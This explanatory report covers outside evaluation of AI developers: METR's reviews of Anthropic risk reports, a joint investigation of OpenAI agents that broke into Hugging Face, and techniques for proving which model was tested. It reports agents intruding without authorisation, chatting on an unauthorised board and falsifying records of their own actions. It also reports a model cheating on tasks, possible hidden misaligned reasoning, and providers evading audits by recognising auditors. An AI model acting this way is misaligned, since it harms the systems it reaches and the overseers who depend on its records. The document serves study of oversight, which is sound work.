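METR received a draft on 20 August 2025. It also got an unredacted version, sample data from Anthropic's earlier alignment tests, and a critique by an internal Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about what it had seen when testing an early version of the model. That gave METR one source outside the company, though Apollo had also depended on Anthropic for access.

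After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, so that it could put the same questions to people separately and look for differences. Anthropic agreed and posted an open call for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees in private and arrange individual interviews.

By the time it published, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's answers. This is only slightly reassuring. If one answer was wrong and one in five of the relevant employees knew it, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching someone who knew, while ten such interviews would have a chance of about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10). However, volunteers aren't a random sample, and only a few people in the company may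 be able to answer a question about training.

METR had also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available inside the company, so that employees could object if it contained something false. This is sensible because it takes almost no effort and reaches far more people than interviews do. But it conflicts with the plan to interview people who haven't read the answers, so an evaluator that wants to do both should do the interviews first. Evaluators working inside a developer, as OpenAI agreed to in the autumn of 2026, may have more time to do both.

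### Five follow-up questions

After reading the written answers and the draft, METR wanted more detail on five points, including how Anthropic knew that its monitors, the automated systems that look for bad behaviour by its models, were accurate. Anthropic sent evidence, and METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of transcripts. METR and Anthropic's researchers decided that this would reveal little because the behaviour in those transcripts didn't closely match what the monitors were looking for, so METR had only Anthropic's evidence. Outside testers have since found flaws in internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*.

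METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model and what the company had done about it, and Anthropic supplied evidence on this. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of failures to comply with its safety policy relating to sabotage. This answer does not rule out that an employee had a complaint but was too nervous to make it.

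The fourth question was about effective compute, which is an estimate of how much computation a model's training would have needed if the methods had stayed the same. If a company uses three times as much computation and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and a huge increase in effective compute would have cast doubt on that.

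Anthropic first sent a little information about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the efficiency gains and said whether the model's final score on a programming benchmark matched predictions from early in training. METR says it was "not able to directly verify" the estimates. An outsider could perhaps check the amount of computation against hardware records, but the efficiency gains would be harder to check because the estimates depend on the company's own comparisons of training methods.

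These estimates and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that METR thought important to its assessment. The public therefore had to rely on METR's reading of figures that METR had itself taken on trust from Anthropic. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic did add to the public report that it had shared such an estimate.

### The chain-of-thought correction

METR's remaining question was about how Anthropic had trained the chain of thought. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards some attempts more than others. If the scoring system penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. In that case, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and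 monitors that read it may miss more cheating.

In the checklist, Anthropic indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible". It then revised parts of its risk report. It later described publicly, in the Haiku 4.5 system card, how it had dealt with such pressures in Opus 4 and two other models.

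METR's question prompted the investigation that led Anthropic to correct its first answer before publication. That answer was wrong, or at least too confident. METR had chosen the subject because its own conclusion depended on it, and a question about how much pressure there was is probably harder to answer from memory than one about whether there was any. Anthropic's reviewers might have found the mistake anyway.

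Still, METR did not find the error. It had no training records that contradicted Anthropic's first answer, and Anthropic did the investigation that produced the second. If Anthropic had repeated that the pressure was negligible, METR would probably have had to accept that or record its doubts. METR's account also does not indicate that it could check the new answer independently. The episode suggests that Anthropic was answering in good faith, since a developer that wanted to mislead METR would be unlikely to look for the mistake and then report it. It is therefore very limited evidence of what questioning would achieve with a developer that was not answering in good faith.

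The correction affected METR's judgement. METR argued that Opus 4 might have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, and that training pressure made this more plausible. It marked two of Anthropic's three main claims "mostly agree" and was slightly less confident in the overall conclusion. It still thought the risk of sabotage was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. The same mistake about training could matter much more with a more capable model.

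METR published its review on 28 October, the same day Anthropic published its report. An earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the figures don't show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed. But the report clearly improved during the review, and most readers saw only the improved version.

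### Reviews of the original and the revision

In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February, then reviewed a revised version from 3 March, and published both reviews. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The second review lists two significant issues and six minor ones that METR dropped because of the revision. Readers can therefore see which weaknesses Anthropic addressed only after METR pointed them out.

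According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, sometimes through several rounds of messages. When an answer removed an objection but Anthropic hadn't put the information in its report, METR labelled the objection "resolved by private correspondence". The label shows readers which parts of METR's agreement depend on statements they can't see.

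In one case, Anthropic had used AI to scan its reinforcement learning tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first considered the lack of information about the scan a significant issue, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic sent the results, described a human review and supplied the results of further scans. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. Its basic human review of these found that they didn't seem more worrying than the rest.

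In another exchange, Anthropic admitted problems with a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the published score indicated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes seem right. An error that makes the model look more dangerous isn't alarming in itself, but it is a reason to check the other experiments more carefully.

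Anthropic claimed that its efforts to give Opus 4.6 a good character had been largely effective. METR could question this without relying on Anthropic's records because it had some evidence of its own. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it had used different software for the two models and hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way. METR mostly agreed with the claim about character, but was uncertain about a separate claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

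### The same survey, reviewed twice

The March and May reviews both covered Anthropic's staff survey, in which the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR missed this in March. It compared Anthropic's summary of the survey with the model's system card and saw that the summary overstated the results, but still wrote that all five people who had first answered differently had changed their answers to negative ones.

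METR caught the overstatement by comparing two of the company's documents, but accepted the company's account of what happened next. The documents agreed on that point, so comparing them could not have revealed the error. The error came to light two months later, through a further question about something METR had already reviewed.

METR also became much more critical of the survey. In March it already thought a small staff survey was weak evidence about the model's abilities, but it treated Anthropic's description of the results as a minor issue. In May it called the miscounted answer a significant issue. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original report. Its view changed partly because the section it reviewed in May relied much more heavily on the survey.

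For its May review, METR reused some non-public information from an earlier review. An evaluator that reviews the same company repeatedly can check whether its answers have changed, and a company that knows this has a reason to be consistent. However, both sets of answers come from the company, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is true.

METR published two more reviews in the autumn, both of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to METR's list of updates, the 20 October review covered "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and the 5 November one covered automated research and development. In the meantime, thezvi (2026) had pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, had not done so.

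In October 2025, Anthropic's report and METR's review came out together, after two months of private revision. In 2026, METR's reviews came out after Anthropic had released its reports, two to three months after in the case of the August report. Reviewing after publication lets readers see a company's first attempt, but until the review appears they may rely on claims that nobody outside the company has examined. METR also moved from reviewing a whole report to reviewing one section at a time. This leaves more time for each claim, but someone who hears that METR reviewed the report might easily assume that it reviewed everything.

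### A questionnaire for four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR asked about companies rather than single models. Between 16 February and 16 March it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by the same process, which METR describes roughly as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
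2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

This process included a questionnaire. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, OpenAI gave it updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims instead of starting again. This saves everyone a lot of work and lets the evaluator concentrate on the answers that changed. But if nobody at the company notices that something has changed, it may carry over an answer that is no longer true.

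METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report, though it made small changes in the last week for accuracy or to add information. This was a clear improvement for METR, which previously had to submit certain reports to developers for approval. The arrangement didn't last for every type of work, however, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

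A company could leave the process without METR telling anyone, as long as it hadn't yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR offered this to encourage companies to take part, and it may well have worked. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left when it saw its private report. The four that stayed may be the ones with the least to hide, just as a published benchmark score may be the best of many.

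Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes in the report only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. It also admits that, partly to keep good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

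Asking four companies the same questions also helps METR check their answers. If three describe frequent problems with their monitoring and the fourth describes none, METR knows to ask the fourth more questions, because it might have better monitoring or it might not be looking for problems. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies in its public report, so whatever it learned this way mostly stayed private.

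### Raw records at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders study records of what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work, which METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering topics such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and how their reasoning developed.

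The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. They arrived with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying how the intrusion happened, but they can easily leave out agents that discussed it but did something else. The investigators therefore could not use them to work out what proportion of the agents joined in.

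The investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again on 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular unauthorised message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. In total, METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

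With both sets of records, the investigators could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out the transcripts of a tenth of the active agents, about ten of the 100 messages would probably have had no match. From this check, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity, because parts of many were missing. Auditors use the same method to find debts missing from a company's list.

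OpenAI had supplied both sets. The test makes it much less likely that OpenAI left out transcripts by accident, or that it left any out without also altering the messages. The test does not cover conversations that took place elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the same internal system. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen, but had not investigated it carefully.

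Hugging Face provided a small amount of evidence from outside OpenAI. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR's reading of the transcripts supported this. Evaluators usually have no such outside source when they ask about a developer's training methods. They rarely have one for incidents either, unless the agents affect someone else's computers.

The records also changed the explanation of what happened. The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal the answers to their test. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. METR would have found it very hard to reach that conclusion from a questionnaire. The extra visits also corrected smaller mistakes. The investigators had thought that a word that appeared often in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but they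 learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

Besides using documents, the evaluators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had put the data together. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the evaluators estimated them where needed and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

### What the investigators could not read or test

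Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. So METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents searched for patterns, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and picked out a small number of passages for people to examine.

METR describes the agents as "often-unreliable". They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR expects that others remain. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may make that agent's behaviour sound more innocent or more impressive than it was. People could check a passage the agents selected, but could rarely check whether the agents had missed a more important one.

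Another problem in this case was that the agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but isn't confident that it would have. Using a different company's model for at least part of the reading would be an obvious improvement. That model could still share some blind spots with the agents under investigation, but it would have less in common with them.

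The records were not entirely reliable either. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had, but the agents had tampered with some of the records of their own actions. METR estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries made by agents. Those it found were all small experiments and easy to spot. METR thinks larger alterations are unlikely, because it saw nothing more serious than these experiments but short of a complete cover-up, though it can't rule them out. Auditors worry that a company's managers could have changed its records, and here the evaluators had to worry about the agents as well as the company.

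The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers had no access to it. This ruled out the most natural experiment, which is to put the model in a similar situation with some detail changed and see what it does. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied more several times, but they had to know what to ask for.

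Finally, the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

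## Can an evaluator prove which model was tested and how it was trained?

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it took OpenAI's word that the checkpoint behind the API was the final one. Statistics, cryptography and special hardware could replace some of that trust. The methods differ a lot in what they establish and in how much the developer has to cooperate:

| Method | What it can show | What the evaluator still has to trust |
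|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Two services behave differently | That one of them is genuine, and that the other didn't recognise the test |
| Publishing a hash | A file has or hasn't changed | That the file is the one in use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a particular hash produced these results | The cryptography, and the choice of test |
| Secure hardware | A chip ran particular code and weights | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical access to the chip |
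| Replaying training | The declared data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next | That the records cover the whole run |

The highest assurance levels that researchers have proposed presuppose tools of this kind.

Most research on comparing answers is about companies that sell access to someone else's model. These companies have a motive to cheat because they can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. Checking which model is being served is harder for an evaluator who deals directly with a developer.

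### How many answers it takes to tell two models apart

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question in different ways. To tell whether two models are the same, an evaluator has to compare how often each one gives each answer.

Suppose one model answers "A" to some question 60 per cent of the time and another does so 50 per cent of the time. The evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, and a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time when the models are identical. The number of answers needed from each model is:

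n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. Small differences take many answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the first model's figure were 55 per cent and the second's 50, the evaluator would need about 1,560 answers from each.

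A dishonest provider can exploit this by sending only some requests to the substitute. If the real model answers "A" 50 per cent of the time and the provider sends one request in five to the substitute, the evaluator will see "A" 52 per cent of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 9,800 answers from each side, roughly 25 times as many as before. Asking a variety of questions helps, because some questions separate two models much better than others.

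### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this idea from single answers to whole passages. In their main test, a model continues 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens (words or word fragments) each. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates:

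distance = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, the distance between them should be close to zero. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can shuffle the continuations between the two samples many times and recalculate it each time.

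Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, either by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, or by watermarking, which hides statistical patterns in the text. With an average of 10 continuations per snippet, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting the change. It was much worse at detecting a 16-bit version, which differs very little from the original. It could often detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. It nearly always distinguished entirely different models, though for some pairs within Meta's Llama family the chance was only about 75 per cent.

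They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) at nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of all four, so the researchers could run the genuine models themselves. Eleven endpoints failed the test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed them all. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that none of the providers saw the work before publication. The code and a million of the completions are public, so anyone can check the analysis.

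A provider can fail the test without having swapped the model, because it may have quantised the model, changed a setting or introduced a bug. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### How a provider can evade the comparison

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat such tests by mixing the outputs of a large Llama model with those of its quantised version. When a fifth of the outputs came from the quantised version, the equality test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. On smaller models, it caught fewer than 20 per cent of quantised versions even without mixing, much worse than the median Gao and colleagues reported.

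Other methods were no better at detecting quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell original models from quantised ones, and the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An almost identical set-up had earlier distinguished unrelated models with about 98 per cent accuracy. Benchmark scores also differed little, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 per cent on a standard knowledge test and its quantised version scoring 77.8 per cent.

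Asking a model what it is works badly too. Models can often give their family name but not their size, and a provider can instruct a model to claim another identity. Checking for exact word matches with the randomness turned off also failed when Cai and colleagues tried it with two models and 100 questions. The commercial services never exactly matched the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in chips and serving software.

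The best signal available through an API was the log probability, which measures how likely each token was under the model. It shifts when someone changes the weights even slightly, though it also varies somewhat with the hardware and software. The evaluator needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to share the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI shared them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic didn't share any.

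### Cheaper tests and newer models

Researchers have since made these comparisons much cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently favour some options, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. For each of five such questions, the researchers collect 1,000 answers once from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the suspect endpoint at every audit. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference between the two sets of answers at least as large as the one observed if the models were the same.

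The five p-values go into one formula:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a tiny one adds a very large number. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0005. One revealing question is therefore enough, even when the other four are uninformative.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted model. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, audits of 250 requests reached the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents each. These results are for complete substitution. The test also rejected some endpoints that served the claimed model with slightly different settings.

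Such tests have already found problems outside the laboratory. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used one. They audited 24 endpoints at three resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes today could serve a different model tomorrow.

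An evaluator can look for changes without a trusted copy by repeatedly comparing a model's answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year per model with this method and $146 with model equality testing. Nobody could confirm most of the changes, and two providers replied that they couldn't share details.

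Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved something similar without log probabilities. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and an answer that used to alternate becomes constant. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected one of the eight to an entirely different model.

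Their method found suitable prompts on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, but they left out the more expensive ones, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word the model produced. An evaluator who could see the raw chain of thought wouldn't have that problem.

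### When the only reference belongs to the developer

A customer who distrusts a reseller can compare its model's answers with those from the developer's official API, but an evaluator testing an unreleased model has no such reference because the developer runs the only copy. If OpenAI connected METR to the wrong checkpoint, METR could compare that checkpoint's answers only with others that OpenAI supplied.

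The evaluator can still check whether the model changed during the evaluation, and whether the public later received the same one. It would collect a few thousand answers to simple questions at the start, repeat the questions every day, and ask them again of the public model after release. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Miao and colleagues estimate that collecting 5,000 reference answers costs 96 cents. Comparing answers this way would probably have exposed a switch like Meta's with Llama 4 Maverick even if nobody could download the weights.

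The result would often be ambiguous, though, because developers add filters and change the system prompt before a release, and either can alter the answers while the weights stay the same. A mismatch is a good reason to ask the developer what changed, but the evaluator would again have to take the developer's word for it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers have an incentive to swap versions, because the version customers like best may not do best in an audit. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the developer built it. Evaluators could then tell more easily whether they had tested the same model, and a developer that swapped versions would be making an explicit false statement. But an identifier doesn't itself show which weights were tested,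 so something else has to tie it to them.

### Committing to the weights in advance

Before the evaluation, the developer can publish a hash of the weights file, or give the hash to the evaluator, for comparison later. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which ties the developer to one file without revealing it. As far as cryptographers know, constructing a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

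The same method works for other records. A developer could commit to its internal test results before the evaluator reveals its results, so that neither can adjust its figures to suit the other's. For short statements, the developer has to add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, an evaluator who knew that the answer had to be either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which hash matched.

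The commitment doesn't show that the API is using the committed file. A developer could publish the hash of one model and answer the evaluator's questions with another. To detect this, someone has to calculate the hash on the machines that are answering. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights. Calculating a hash would be one of the simplest uses of this access, though the evaluator would still have to trust that the machine it inspected was the one serving the model.

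An outsider also can't use hashes to tell how similar two models are. If a developer quantises a model before serving it, the new file's hash is unrelated to the original's, just as it would be for a completely different model. The system prompt, filters and tools usually aren't in the weights file, so they need separate commitments.

### Proving a test result without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can go further and prove that the committed model produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that works roughly as follows:

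1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that a model whose weights have the published hash gave that answer to that question.
4. It bundles the proofs together, and anyone can check them with a public key.

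An evaluator who checks the bundle must trust the cryptography and the software that builds the circuit, but doesn't have to trust the developer to compute correctly or to be honest about which weights it used. The proof reveals the general type of model, which some developers treat as a secret.

The evaluator should also choose the questions. A developer could prove the scores of 27 variants and publish only the proofs for the best-scoring one, all of which would be valid. A valid proof also doesn't show that the test is good.

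South and colleagues show how the same proofs could cover a model in daily use. In their "predict, then prove" approach, the developer answers customers immediately and supplies the proof of each answer later. Proving an answer only if somebody challenges it takes less computation. If the challenges are random, the sampling arithmetic is the same as for paper records. When 5 per cent of the answers came from some other model, 59 challenges have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The developer couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer unless the committed model could also have given it.

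The difficulty is that producing a proof takes far longer than running the model, although checking one takes milliseconds. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. A language model needs a separate proof for every token, and a frontier developer's agent may write millions of tokens on one task, though the developer can compute the proofs in parallel. South and colleagues demonstrated their system on image classifiers, simpler statistical models and small language models of the GPT-2 type.

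*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sensibly recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography and, for systems that handle a large volume of requests, either proving a sample of them or relying on secure hardware.

### Secure hardware

Some recent processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. Before running a program there, the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed report is called a hardware attestation. An evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer, compares the hash with the one it expected, and sends its questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

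The big advantage over zero-knowledge proofs is speed. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection:

| | With protection | Without | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, one user | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first token, 64 users | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, one user | 99 | 117 | 15% |
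| Tokens per second, 64 users | 943 | 971 | 3% |

A commercial provider serves many users at once and charges by the token, so the 3 per cent overhead matters most to it. That overhead is small, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have the feature too. But a leading model runs on many chips together, so the evaluator would need hardware attestations for all of them and some protection for the data that passes between them. A test on a single chip doesn't measure the overhead this would add.

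Secure hardware can also protect the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators often need to hide their test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the next model on them. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed putting the developer's model and the evaluator's test in the protected area, which produces a signed result without letting either party read the other's material. They built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1.

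The evaluator must still know what the loaded program does. A hardware attestation shows only that the chip ran a particular program. If nobody outside the company has read that program, it could be forwarding every question to a different model. Cai and colleagues therefore want the serving software to be open source. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. The assumption about tampering is harder to rely on when the developer, or a cloud company it pays, keeps the machines in its own building.

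### Proving how a model was trained

Everything so far concerns a finished model. An evaluator who wants to know what went into training needs evidence about a process that may have ended months earlier.

The most direct check is to repeat the training. If the developer hands over the data, the code, the random numbers it used and the final weights, the evaluator can rerun the training and see whether it produces the same weights. This reveals the developer's secrets about the model and its training to the evaluator, and it takes as much compute as the original run.

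*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that keeps the data secret. The developer publishes a hash of each item in the training data. A public source of randomness fixes the order in which the model sees the items, so the developer can't arrange them to its advantage. The developer then trains the model, proves in zero knowledge that it carried out each step correctly, and publishes a hash of the final weights. An outsider can later request any calculation on the hidden data and weights, such as a check for a particular copyrighted picture, and the developer supplies the result with a proof.

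ZkAudit works on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The cheapest complete audit cost $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommendation system. Proving a single training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, while checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. At those speeds, proving one pass through a million images on one machine would take between 18 months and 10 years. The image model, MobileNet v2, is small enough to run on a phone. Leading language models have many thousands of times as many weights and train on trillions of tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still describes proofs of training as something researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype.

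Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a less absolute method in 2023, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with the data and code that lead from each to the next. A verifier reruns the training between only some of these checkpoints. It can also test a checkpoint for traces of the data that the developer claims to have used shortly before, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. The researchers tested the method on small language models such as GPT-2.

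Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and falsifies the records of 10. A verifier who repeats 50 segments at random, using about 5 per cent of the original run's compute, has roughly a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. If the developer falsified only one segment, the chance is 5 per cent. Such checks might deter a developer from lying about half its data, but they are much less useful against a backdoor, which may need only a few examples. Repeated segments also won't match exactly, for the same reasons that two services running the same model produce different text. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful cheat could try to stay within that tolerance.

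Neither method shows what the training was for. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone planting harmful examples in the data. When Apollo Research assesses OpenAI's claim that training did not incentivise subversion, even a perfect proof would show only that OpenAI ran a particular scoring program on particular tasks. Someone at Apollo would still have to read the program and the tasks to judge what behaviour they rewarded, though the proof would confirm that these were the ones OpenAI used.

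### A provider that recognises the auditor

An evaluator who can only ask questions faces a limit that no cleverer test can remove. Imagine an honest provider that always uses model M, and a dishonest one that uses M whenever it recognises an auditor and a substitute otherwise. If the dishonest provider recognises every one of the auditor's questions, the auditor gets exactly the same distribution of answers from both. Therefore, for any test whatsoever:

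chance of accusing the dishonest provider = chance of accusing the honest provider

A test that wrongly flags honest providers 5 per cent of the time will also flag this dishonest one 5 per cent of the time, however many questions the evaluator asks. Volkswagen's software used the same strategy when its cars were tested for emissions on a laboratory's rollers.

Researchers have proved related results for other audits. Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a customer who asks a remote service to explain one decision can't tell a true explanation from an invented one. They compared the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for one reason and gives another. Godinot, Le Merrer, Trédan and colleagues considered a platform that must keep the answers it gave the auditor but can change the model's other answers. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, an auditor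 estimating something like whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often can do no better than choosing questions at random. This is because the tested answers put almost no constraint on the untested ones.

The argument about the two providers assumes that the provider can recognise the auditor, that it has both models available, and that the auditor sees only the answers. The first assumption usually holds when an outside evaluator tests a model before release, because the evaluator logs in through a special account and the provider can recognise it without examining the questions.

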